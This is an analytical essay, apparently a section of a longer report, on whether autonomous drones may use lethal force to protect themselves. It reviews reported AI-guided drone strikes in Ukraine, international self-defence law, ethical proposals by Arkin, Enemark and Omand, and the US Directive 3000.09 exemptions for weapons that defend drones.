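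NPR's account is good evidence that the drone could follow a car the pilot had picked, but the company chose the place and the target, and the test drone carried no explosive. The company, which sells the unit, also claims that it costs from $150 and makes drones two to five times as likely to hit, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Ukraine's defence ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September 2026, and that people decide whether to use it. Those strikes were mostly on the ground, so the increase is little evidence of how often interceptors hit the right aircraft.

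"Flying objects" is also a very broad category. As long as a pilot picks the target, the software only has to keep tracking it. If the software picked the target, it would have to tell a Shahed from a light aircraft or a helicopter. That is much harder, and the test did not involve it.

Even when a pilot has picked the target, they may have little time to change their mind. At the speeds in the earlier chase example, a drone that locks on at 500 metres takes about a minute to hit its target from behind, but only about two seconds head-on. The pilot may also lose the link to the drone. McAuliffe reports that in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank after the drone lost communications. A person had approved the target but could no longer call off the attack.

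Some developers want to leave even less to the pilot. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, was building a battery of 64 interceptors that would need people only at the last step. Ukraine is also testing uncrewed platforms that detect and track Shaheds by themselves, according to Glavcom's Ukrainian news report *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі*. Detecting and tracking a drone is different from deciding to destroy it, and neither report describes an interceptor that killed a person. There is even less public evidence from outside Ukraine, where the American Reaper that shot down aerial targets with rockets had a remote crew.

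Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that a defender who refuses to let AI make decisions will lose to an attacker who allows it. He said machines decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours or even days. Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in this argument, and in his own company's demonstration a pilot selected the target without such a delay. The argument is more convincing when incoming drones outnumber pilots.

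### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target and killing people was an attack rather than an act of defence. On 6 July 2026, Russian forces sent about six small drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Hindustan Times, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone's software had most likely picked out the station's propane tanks as its target.

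Ukrainian officials and drone specialists based this account on wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting radio signals. Inside two of them, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for robots and other machines that process images. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code that listed the drone's targets.

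Code for recognising and attacking particular objects is the most important part of this evidence, because it comes much closer than a camera and a Jetson to proving that a drone chose its own targets. The camera and Jetson can also help a drone navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, as Calibre Defence explains in an article on the Russian V2U.

But Ukrainian officials control access to that evidence. They showed reporters two largely intact drones, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. The link between the code and the fatal explosion therefore depends on the officials' word. The link is reasonable because the drones flew together and had no apparent way to receive orders, but an independent examination would make it stronger.

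Experts also disagree about how autonomous the drone was. Ruberry (2026) calls it fully autonomous in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, while McAuliffe calls its autonomy partial because people picked the general area. By the Pentagon's definition, the drone was autonomous if its software made the final choice of target. People always choose something about a weapon's mission, if only where to launch it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) draws this distinction in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

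The strike shows that a drone can recognise the right kind of object and still kill people who were not its target. The Insider reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the petrol station. If so, a flying error was the immediate cause of the deaths, and better recognition of propane tanks would not have prevented it. Software that recognises a tank also may not detect people sheltering nearby. The people who sent explosives to a petrol station beside homes created much of the danger, since a direct hit on the tanks could have killed people too.

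This is somewhat relevant to defence, because a defensive shot can also miss and hit a building. But the strike provides little evidence about whether a drone under attack could identify its attacker. The propane tanks were stationary, and the software didn't have to work out whether they were hostile or decide within seconds to save itself. A drone defending itself might have to judge whether a fast object approaching from behind is hostile, then aim at it while both are moving.

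The strike also can't be used to calculate an error rate. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, but nobody outside Russia knows how many flew or what they aimed at. It is also unclear whether a human pilot would have avoided the building.

### The reported test near Bakhmut

The evidence for an earlier case is much weaker. In June 2026, Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten autonomous quadcopters to the front line near Bakhmut two years earlier. He said they searched for targets and attacked with no connection to an operator. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

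This is a manufacturer's claim about the power of a technology he works on. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine's government has not confirmed it and officially fields no drones that select and attack targets by themselves. Kokhanovskyy admitted to a test that went against official policy, which makes the claim somewhat more credible but doesn't confirm what the drones did.

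By his own account, the drones sent back no video, so nobody saw them choose a target. The people who flew over later could see bodies and a truck, but on an active front line something else might have hit them. McAuliffe also questions whether the drones selected their targets independently, because of reports that they were pre-programmed. A drone that flies to a stored location and explodes there might leave the same scene as one that recognised a soldier.

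Even if the claim is true, it gives little information about the drones' accuracy. Kokhanovskyy said that the drones would kill everything they saw, which suggests that people relied on choosing an area where they expected only enemies. That precaution can't be relied on when a drone is defending itself, because anyone might come near it. The reported test was also an attack, and no account describes the soldiers threatening the drones.

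### Cases that may have gone unrecorded

No case has been confirmed, but some may have happened. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. The Bakhmut claim took about two years to become public. Armies may also prefer not to admit that a machine decided to kill someone.

Technical limits make it less likely that many such cases remain hidden. Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, said that autonomous drone technology still fell short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*, though she had also described Zaporizhzhia as the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. However, a crude gun that fired at anything approaching fast would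 not need such technology.

Confirming a case would require evidence that the drone's software could open fire by itself and that the drone was attacked before it fired. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the code because some of the drones failed to explode. A drone that successfully defended itself might fly home with that evidence aboard, leaving the other side with only the wreckage of its own aircraft.

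## Whether a machine may use lethal force to save itself

The Predator drone that fired at an Iraqi jet in 2002 had nobody aboard, so it is hard to say whose self-defence the shot was. Lawyers use "self-defence" for three different rights, which belong to states, military units and people. A drone has none of these rights, so anyone justifying its shot must rely on one held by a state, unit or person, or on the separate rules that let armed forces attack an enemy in war.

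### Three rights called self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Its phrase "individual or collective self-defence" means self-defence by states acting alone or together, not by individual people.

A military unit's right of self-defence lets its commander respond to an attack on the spot. Henderson and Cavanagh (2014), in *Unit Self-Defence*, cite a definition that covers hostile intent as well as hostile acts, so a commander need not always wait for the other side to fire. The US standing rules of engagement, which Lin (2016) quotes in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, give American commanders an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units.

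A person's right to protect life is mainly a matter of criminal law. It also covers protecting someone else, but Henderson and Cavanagh explain that this applies only if that person could lawfully have used force too. This condition is a problem for a drone's operator, who is usually far from danger, because the drone is not a person and has no right that the operator could exercise on its behalf.

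Lawyers disagree about where a military unit's right to defend itself comes from. Henderson and Cavanagh, both Australian air force officers, regard "unit self-defense" as a term from rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may fire. They argue that it has no independent legal basis and rests on the state's and each person's right of self-defense. Wani (2015), in *国際法における“unit self-defense”の法的性質と意義*, a Japanese law article, sets out three rival theories, in which the right belongs to the state, to individuals or to the unit itself. Trumbull (2013) observed that scholars had not carefully examined the right's source or scope, although military rules assert it.

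The right of self-defence could cover a drone with no one aboard if the right is really the state's, because the drone belongs to the state's armed forces, but not if it comes from people's right to protect their lives.

### What a state must show

Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, sets out the conditions for a state's use of force. The force must be necessary, meaning that no peaceful measure would halt the attack. It must also meet a requirement of immediacy. The longer a state waits after an attack, the more its response looks like a reprisal, which is illegal. The state must aim to stop the attack, not to hit a more valuable target that it would like to destroy anyway.

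Proportionality limits the scale of the response. Some lawyers compare the casualties and damage on each side, while others consider how much force it takes to stop the attack. Kleczkowska takes a middle position, that the response should be reasonably in scale with the attack unless the defensive aim justifies more. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice found that the destruction of two Iranian frigates and a number of other vessels and aircraft was out of proportion to the mining of one American warship, which had not sunk.

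States disagree about how serious an attack must be before Article 51 of the UN Charter applies. The International Court of Justice has held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The United States believes that any illegal use of force is enough, according to an article published by SPIL Mumbai, an Indian student law society. SCSPI, a Chinese research group on the South China Sea, objects in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules* that an American military handbook lowers the threshold without other countries' agreement. Two governments confronting each other over a disputed sea could therefore disagree about whether an attack on a drone triggers the right of self-defense.

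Kleczkowska finds no legal reason to rule out autonomous weapons for self-defence. She considers it plainly lawful to use them to intercept missiles already in flight, since the attack has begun. But she advises against using them to strike before an attack, because the law on early strikes is vague and the weapons are unpredictable. A drone that fires at an aircraft because it looks threatening is much closer to striking before an attack than to intercepting a missile.

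### Different tests in war

In an armed conflict, further rules apply to each attack, whichever side started the war. The 1977 treaty that contains many of these rules defines an attack as violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) notes that this definition is widely accepted for naval warfare too. A drone that shoots at its attacker must therefore follow the same rules as a bombing raid.

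Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian property. Proportionality means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to check the target and choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm.

Proportionality has two meanings that people often confuse. In the law on self-defence, it limits how much force a state may use to stop an attack, and in the law on conducting a war, it limits the harm a particular strike may do to civilians. A state acting in self-defence may have to satisfy both, as the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

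### A helicopter over a disputed sea

Suppose one country's armed drone patrols waters that another country also claims, and the two are not at war. A military helicopter from the other country, with four people aboard, flies towards the drone at 60 m/s. The drone's camera first tracks the helicopter at 1,200 m. A shot would be of little use once the helicopter is within 300 m, so there are 15 seconds to decide whether to fire.

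The approach alone is not an armed attack. The crew may want to photograph the drone or escort it away, and they probably believe it is intruding in their airspace. If the drone's owner treats the approach as hostile intent and fires, it kills four people based on a guess about what they meant to do.

If the helicopter opens fire, the case for shooting back is stronger but still doubtful. Under the court's standard, an attempt to destroy one uncrewed aircraft may not be grave enough to count as an armed attack. Under the American standard, the attempt would count if it was illegal, which depends partly on whose airspace it happened in. Shooting back would also have to be necessary. A state has no general duty to put up with an attack, but if the drone could escape by diving or turning away, its owner would struggle to show that force was the only option. If the helicopter misses and heads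 home, the attack is over, and shooting it down then would be a reprisal.

Proportionality is the hardest condition to meet. The shot fails if the test compares losses, because four deaths far outweigh the loss of a machine. It might pass if the test only limits force to what is needed to stop the attack. A shot in peacetime could therefore conceivably be lawful, but only if several contested readings of the law are all accepted. Nobody can work through them in 15 seconds, so the government would have to settle its position before the drone took off.

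If the two countries were at war, an enemy military helicopter would be a lawful target even if its crew had not noticed the drone, so nobody would need to claim self-defence. But the drone's operators would have to distinguish it from a medical or civilian rescue helicopter, take feasible precautions, and consider any fishing boats below that the missile or wreckage might hit.

That calculation covers only civilians, so it leaves out the four crew members. Their deaths are a strong reason not to shoot in peacetime but no reason not to shoot in wartime. The camera shows the same helicopter in both cases, so a person has to tell the drone which rules apply. That setting could be wrong if fighting started or stopped while the drone had no contact with its base.

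### No life to defend

The main objection to letting a drone kill in self-defence is that it has no life to defend. People may sometimes kill an attacker because their own lives are in danger and they can't reasonably protect themselves in another way. A drone may be expensive, but it can't be killed or injured, so killing a person to save it needs some other justification.

Klein, a US Navy officer, made a legal version of this argument in *The Problematic Nexus*, when the Predator was the only armed drone in the American inventory. He argued that the "self" in unit self-defence means people and not equipment, though he accepted that this was open to debate. In his example, an unknown missile battery tracks an aircraft with its radar in peacetime. A crew on board may attack the battery, because the radar shows hostile intent and their lives are at risk, but the operators of an uncrewed aircraft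 have no right to fire because nobody on board is in danger.

Lin raised almost the same case in 2016 and gave no answer. He thought the result would depend on circumstances and that militaries would have to interpret or rewrite their rules. In the comments under his own article, Henderson asked another lawyer whether that lawyer's research covered force to defend the drone itself, and it did not. These are only a few writers, but their uncertainty suggests that a commander could not count on a settled rule.

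One reply is that a drone may be protecting people indirectly, for example by watching over a patrol. This reply is strong when the soldiers are already under fire and the drone is their only support, but much weaker on a routine flight. If losing the drone adds a 2% chance that one soldier will later die, the expected loss is one-fiftieth of a life, while a missile that hits the helicopter will probably kill all four people aboard.

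Ordinary morality gives an attacker less protection than a victim, so a defender of the shot could object that these lives should not count equally, because the helicopter's crew chose to attack. But the crew over the disputed sea attacked a machine, perhaps honestly believing that it had entered their country's airspace. It is hard to see how they lost their claim not to be killed by doing that, unless they knew that people depended on the drone.

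Another reply is that the drone is state property and the state may defend its armed forces. Klein allows two exceptions of this kind. Senior leaders could designate a strategically important drone as a national asset, which would bring it under national self-defence. Commanders could also list drones as "mission essential equipment", a category of property that American forces may use force to protect.

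These labels are better at settling whether force is authorized than whether it is morally justified. An operator can see from a label that superiors have approved the use of force, but the label does not change what the shot would save. Klein recommends listing all armed drones as mission essential until they are available in large numbers, which makes permission to kill depend partly on the supply of replacements. The label may reflect a real danger to people when a scarce drone warns of missile launches, but it mostly reflects the drone's price when the drone only takes photographs.

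The strongest reply is that armed forces may attack enemy combatants in war whether or not anyone is in danger. This probably covers the Ukrainian drone boats that shot down Russian military helicopters. It is a complete legal answer if the war is real and the target is correctly identified, but it abandons the claim of self-defence. It doesn't justify the use of force by a peacetime patrol drone, or excuse a drone that mistakes an airliner for a fighter jet. It also doesn't require anyone to fire, so a commander can still decide that saving the drone is not worth the risk of a mistake.

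### Robots that can afford to wait

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could behave better than soldiers, partly because they don't need to protect themselves. A frightened soldier may shoot at a figure he can't identify because waiting could be fatal. A robot can hold fire until the identification is more certain, and its owner can accept losing it if that never happens. Kleczkowska quotes a similar point from the legal scholar Marco Sassóli, who noted that a robot feels no fear and "has no survival instinct".

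This fits the very high firing threshold calculated earlier for a drone that guards only itself, and it also fits the accidents. The captain of the Vincennes was protecting a crew and had the attack on the Stark in mind. A ship with no one aboard could have let flight 655 come closer in the same position.

Klein gives an example from the Kosovo war of how accepting more risk to aircraft can protect civilians. Crewed aircraft had to stay above 15,000 feet to avoid enemy fire, and aircrew once attacked what they believed was a column of troops. The column contained refugees, and many civilians died. Some people speculated that the aircrew might have identified the column correctly if they had flown lower. Klein therefore recommends that drones with equally good sensors generally fly lower than crewed aircraft.

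But having no survival instinct doesn't guarantee restraint, because programmers can easily give a drone the equivalent of one by setting a low firing threshold. Arkin's argument shows that designers can choose restraint with little loss of human life and gives them a reason to, but they may not do so.

The usual objection is that commanders will not accept the losses. A drone that never shoots back would be an easy target, and an enemy who learned this could destroy a whole fleet with little effort. Even Klein, who thought drones had no right of self-defence, wanted friendly forces to have permission to protect them while they were scarce. An air force running short of Reapers has an obvious reason to want the same permission.

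The objection is weak for cheap drones, because armies already expect to lose many of them. It is stronger for expensive drones, but it mostly supports better jamming, decoys, escape manoeuvres and the interception of uncrewed attackers, all of which a commander can use without putting a crew at risk. It supports shooting at crewed aircraft only if those measures fail and losing the drone would matter enough to justify killing people, which returns to the original argument about what the drone is for.

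### Force only to protect people

In *Towards an Armed Drone Code of Ethics*, Enemark (2023) proposes a principle of Urgent Other-Defence. Operators should use an armed drone only to protect people who face an immediate threat of death or serious injury, so a drone should not use lethal force when only the drone itself is at risk. The code is voluntary, and a shorter version in E-International Relations (2023) presents it as a higher standard than the law of war requires.

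Enemark is mainly concerned with strikes on individuals far from any fighting. He points out that many drone operators prefer and take pride in missions that protect soldiers or civilians under attack, because their purpose is to save lives. He rejects a broad idea of "imminence" that would let states kill people who might become dangerous at some unspecified time.

He does not discuss a drone under attack, but the rule clearly would not allow the patrol drone over the disputed sea to fire at the helicopter, since nobody's life is in immediate danger. A drone could fire at an aircraft that was attacking a convoy. A drone supporting soldiers under fire could arguably also shoot at an aircraft that attacked it, because losing the drone would immediately expose the soldiers.

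In wartime the rule is stricter than the law, and armies would probably object. It would forbid a drone from attacking an enemy helicopter returning to base, even though the helicopter might come back an hour later and kill people. A country fighting an invasion is unlikely to give up such targets. Governments could more easily adopt the rule for peacetime patrols, or only for shots a drone fires to defend itself, where they would lose some equipment but few military options.

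The code also leaves out many of the machines now used in Ukraine. It covers only reusable aircraft, which excludes drone boats, ground robots and drones that crash into their targets. It would also exclude the missile-armed Shahed, even though its missile threatens a crew in the same way as a Reaper's. Enemark's reasoning about immediate danger applies whether or not a drone can land again, so a wider version of the code would make sense.

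### David Omand's change of mind

A drone could follow such a rule by itself only if its software could judge who was in danger and how much force was justified. Sir David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, once thought this impossible for ground warfare. A commission on drones that he chaired concluded in 2014 that nobody could program autonomous weapons to tell civilians from combatants or to judge proportionality, as the Geneva Conventions require. In June 2026 he said that advances in AI had changed his mind. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* is based on those remarks.

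Omand now thinks it should be possible to train an AI system to act ethically. Commanders would assign weights to considerations such as civilian harm, military effect, confidence in the identification and the consequences of waiting. The system would then choose the action that scored best under those weights, without being a moral agent itself. People would supervise it and step in when circumstances changed, but they would not approve each shot.

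He mainly argues that attacks by hypersonic missiles or drone swarms leave no time for anything else. He gives the example of a British or French warship with only seconds to respond to a swarm in the Strait of Hormuz. He also says Russia and China have already fielded weapons that use lethal force without a person's decision, and he sees no realistic prospect of a treaty to ban them.

The warship has a crew, so this argument supports defending people but doesn't show that a drone may kill to save itself. Under Omand's own scheme, if a commander gave a high weight to a pilot's life and a low weight to an empty drone, the system would let the drone be destroyed.

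The best part of Omand's proposal is that the weights would be explicit and open to audit. An investigator could see that a commander had valued a drone at a tenth of a life, whereas a person's reasons for a three-second decision are hard to recover. Omand also expects the system to make fewer errors than people do, but he cites no tests to support this. Good weights would not have helped the Patriot system that classified a Tornado as a missile, because it would have applied them to the wrong facts.

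Kleczkowska reports a more basic objection, that designers can't foresee all the conditions that determine whether force is necessary and proportionate at the moment of an attack. A machine might mistake a frightened civilian's nervous behaviour for a threat. Omand accepts that hard cases will remain, and he considers the sea an easier setting than a crowded city. His change of mind is notable because he led the earlier commission, but he is judging what engineers should be able to build, and nobody has yet shown that such a system works in combat.

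### Who answers for a shot that nobody could stop

If a drone fires before anyone can react, blaming the supervisor would be unfair. Klein saw early that it would be hard to decide who was responsible. After American F-16 pilots allegedly bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan in April 2002, investigators could identify the aircrew to hold to account. If an autonomous aircraft had dropped the bombs, he wrote, responsibility might lie with the programmers, the squadron's commander, the senior commander who approved the aircraft's use, or all of them.

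Omand points to the commander who set the weights. Kleczkowska looks more broadly at the stages before the shot, and thinks its legality depends mostly on how people programmed the weapon and whether they activated it in suitable circumstances. Whoever activates it should know its limits and be able to foresee the kinds of action it might take, though not the exact action.

In the disputed-sea example, engineers trained the drone to recognize threats and officials accepted its test results. A commander then enabled automatic fire and chose the patrol route, and an operator launched the drone. If the commander knew that crewed helicopters approached patrol drones there every week, most of the blame belongs with the commander. If the manufacturer hid that the software confused helicopters with interceptors, much of the blame shifts to the manufacturer. The operator, who had two seconds to object,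 deserves little blame unless they ignored an earlier warning.

Sometimes there may be no one to punish. Criminal law generally excuses honest and reasonable mistakes, and several small errors by different people can add up to a disaster that none of them could have predicted. This already happens with weapons that people fire. The American inquiry into the Tornado shooting, which killed two men, found no negligence. The state can still owe an explanation and compensation, and it must correct the rules or the software before it uses the weapon again.

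Enemark would not accept that outcome in exchange for automation. His code includes a principle of Human Agency, meant to prevent unjust results for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. It requires a person who is indispensable to selecting and engaging targets, can interact with the AI in time, and could fairly be blamed. A drone that can kill without giving a person time to veto the strike would fail at least the second requirement.

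Taken literally, the principle would also rule out automatic fire by ships' guns such as the Phalanx. A navy could reasonably refuse to give that up, because sailors would die during the delay. If an owner disables a lone drone's automatic fire against crewed aircraft, only the drone is put at risk. The owner has a good reason to leave it disabled if they can't name, before take-off, the person who would answer for a mistaken killing.

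## What governments require of defensive autonomous weapons

In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. The policy, Directive 3000.09, applies to the Pentagon but not to the CIA, which has also used armed drones. It does not ban any weapon, but some weapons need approval from senior officials, while others only go through ordinary procurement. In 2023 the Pentagon removed the requirement for senior approval for some weapons that defend drones.

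### The 2012 and 2023 texts

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted some defensive weapons from senior review even though they chose their own targets. To qualify, a weapon had to defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against a time-critical or saturation attack, have a person supervising it, and be barred from selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version kept this exemption, slightly reworded, and added another for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

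| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Defending crewed bases, ships and vehicles | Exempt if a person supervises, the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack, and the weapon does not select humans as targets | Exempt on similar conditions, but only against "materiel targets"; the weapon can be somewhere else, linked by a network |
| Defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if an operator supervises, the targets are materiel and the vehicle is on operations; no condition about the kind of attack |
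| Jamming and similar non-lethal force against equipment | Exempt | Exempt |
| Lost control link on an uncrewed vehicle | A semi-autonomous weapon must not attack a target that nobody selected | No such clause |
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant limits |
| Changes to a weapon that has passed review | No explicit test for when a new review is necessary | Substantial changes to its software, mission, surroundings or targets require a new review |
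| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot cover the legal review | Makes no exception for the legal review, though a separate clause still requires one |

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, compared the two versions clause by clause. He led the group that drafted the first one and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a research institute. He noticed that the exemption for weapons defending drones omits a condition that applies to weapons defending crewed ships, which are exempt only if they are for time-critical or saturation attacks. A weapon guarding a drone is therefore exempt even if its operator would have ten minutes to approve the shot.

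If the purpose of automatic fire is to save lives, requiring that an attack be urgent matters more when the target is a drone, because waiting for approval puts only the drone at risk. The directive does not explain why it omits this condition for drones. The omission may reflect an assumption that any attack on a drone would be urgent, but in that case repeating the condition would have had no drawback.

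The 2012 text required designers to make sure that a drone with a semi-autonomous weapon would not start choosing its own targets when jamming cut it off. The 2023 text drops this requirement but partly makes up for it by no longer counting a weapon with any autonomous mode as semi-autonomous. A drone that begins to pick targets when it loses contact therefore needs senior review, unless it qualifies for one of the other exemptions.

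### What senior review adds

A weapon that needs senior review must get approval from three officials before formal development, and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

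At the first stage, reviewers check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commanders intend, and that the testing plans are realistic. At the second stage, they look at the test results and the operators' training. They also confirm that someone will monitor the weapon in service and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

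Most of these requirements also apply to exempt weapons, so the review mainly changes who checks that they are met. The service that wants an exempt weapon is largely responsible for meeting the standards, but a weapon under senior review must also satisfy officials outside that service.

Only the review requires officials to verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". For a self-defending drone, this is where someone would ask what happens when an ambulance helicopter flies up behind it. Without the review, the service must still follow the law of war and reduce the chance of unintended engagements. Those duties address some of the same risks, but they don't require a senior official to ask that question.

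The review's practical effect is hard to know. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or those that did had received waivers. In January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether this had changed. Even if no weapon has undergone the review, it can still influence designs, because a programme manager might add a human approval step to avoid it. Programme managers no longer have that incentive for weapons that defend drones.

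The directive also doesn't apply to laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments, Michael Horowitz told reporters. Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study described earlier, was the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy when the 2023 version came out. Because these stages are exempt, a drone that defends itself could be well advanced, and already in trials, before anyone had to decide whether it needed a review.

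### What still binds an exempt weapon

The exemption depends on how a service intends to use a weapon. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must require a written record of why the weapon qualifies, before development and again before it enters service. Commanders in the field need specific approval to modify the weapon or use it outside the exemption. If the weapon can't finish an engagement within the limits its operators intended, it must stop or request more operator input.

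The definition of "operator-supervised" requires the weapon to be designed so that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. The glossary lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, then, a drone that can keep firing after it loses contact with its operator is not operator-supervised, so it would not qualify for the exemption and would need senior review.

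The same definition could exclude a drone that gives its supervisor too little time to veto an attack. The crew of a ship's gun can stop firing after a first burst at the wrong object, perhaps before it hits anything. A drone that fires one missile at a helicopter may kill everyone aboard, so its supervisor has to act before the launch or soon after it.

Breaking Defense reads the rules more loosely. It interprets the separate clause on networked defence as letting a weapon fire even when the network is down, the remote operator can't see anything and nobody is on site. That reading works only if a weapon counts as operator-supervised when its link works most of the time. The directive does not specify how reliable the link must be or how many seconds an operator needs. The strict reading fits the definition better, but the military service that wants the weapon may well prefer the loose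 one.

The directive doesn't set a firing threshold either. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and specifies that this does not mean never engaging targets. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee minimum standards of risk and reliability, which Scharre expected to help determine how safe an autonomous weapon has to be. Until those standards exist, two military services could follow the directive and set very different thresholds.

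### Whether a crewed helicopter is "materiel"

Both exemptions for lethal autonomous weapons in the 2023 text are limited to materiel targets. It is unclear from the glossary whether a crewed helicopter counts as materiel, because the entry for that term only refers readers to the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms.

Scharre explains that the word is the military's term for equipment, as opposed to people. His examples of permitted targets include aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles. He believes the Pentagon merely simplified the 2012 wording, which let supervised weapons attack anything except humans selected as targets. His opinion does not bind the Pentagon, but he is unusually well placed to know what the original clause meant.

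The history of the exemption also supports his reading. Aegis and Patriot defend against aircraft as well as missiles, and both have highly automated modes for heavy attacks. If crewed aircraft were not materiel, a navy ship could not rely on the exemption for a weapon meant to stop a wave of bombers. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted that result.

The rule can also be read more narrowly. Someone who programs a weapon to attack military helicopters knows that nearly all of them carry people, so claiming that the weapon selects only the machine is a little artificial. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, raised this problem with Breaking Defense. He said there was "a lot of vagueness" in letting a robot fight tanks as long as it does not target humans, since tanks have humans inside.

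The broader reading is probably correct given how the text is worded, and it leaves the crew with very little protection. The word "materiel" restricts what the weapon's software may look for. This restriction would stop a ground robot from automatically shooting at a soldier on foot who was aiming a rocket launcher at it, but not from shooting at a vehicle with soldiers inside. Nor would it have protected the crews of the Mi-8 helicopters that Ukraine's drone boats shot down. The Pentagon could end the dispute by limiting the drone-defence exemption to uncrewed targets.

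### Criticism and defence of the exemption

Kallenborn also criticized the word "defending" as too broad, since almost any weapon on a drone over enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies. Because an enemy might attack the robot, an army could give it an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and the robot could then open fire if it wandered near a tank formation.

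His example shows why the missing condition about time-critical attacks matters. With that condition, the robot dog's cannon would have to be for stopping an attack that was under way or about to happen. A commander could otherwise argue that destroying a parked anti-aircraft vehicle defends every drone that might later fly past. The argument might fail, since the plain meaning of "defending" suggests some connection to an attack, but the text does not rule it out.

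Human Rights Watch objects to the directive more generally because it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. The directive allows both if enough officials approve, and the review can be waived when the need is urgent. The directive also does not specify what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. According to Just Security, the US government has described the phrase as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the circumstances. This flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers weapons from torpedoes to missile defence, but it gives the designer of a self-defending drone little guidance.

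Human Rights Watch also worries about a change to the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators had not meant to target, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. A missile that misses a helicopter and lands on a house might fall outside the new wording. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. Both versions also include unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so the gap is probably smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests.

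It is milder on defensive weapons, accepting that an exception for intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks on materiel "may be legitimate". However, it describes the exempt weapons as semi-autonomous, when the clause covers autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision, so the exception is broader than that description suggests. Its concession also does not address the drone-defence clause, which is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks.

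There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Much of what attacks a drone is itself uncrewed, such as a missile or an interceptor, and shooting those down is no more troubling than when ships' guns do it, as they have for decades. Scharre points out that the Pentagon can now put a supervised weapon like Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. If that vessel sails with a crewed fleet, its survival may protect sailors. Breaking Defense similarly argues that if an enemy jams a defensive network before a missile attack, a weapon that can still fire could save lives, although a technical fault could also kill people.

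Supporters could add that an exempt weapon still has to pass tests and a legal review. Requiring three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to examine every such gun might delay equipment troops need without making it much safer.

This case is strong when the target is a missile or another drone, and when people depend on the vehicle under attack, but weak when a lone surveillance drone shoots at a crewed aircraft. The 2023 clause exempts all of these situations, so arguments for the first two support an exemption that also covers the last.

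### New American documents in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how American forces choose targets. It did not announce or publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained it, and NDTV carried the report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It also discusses future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

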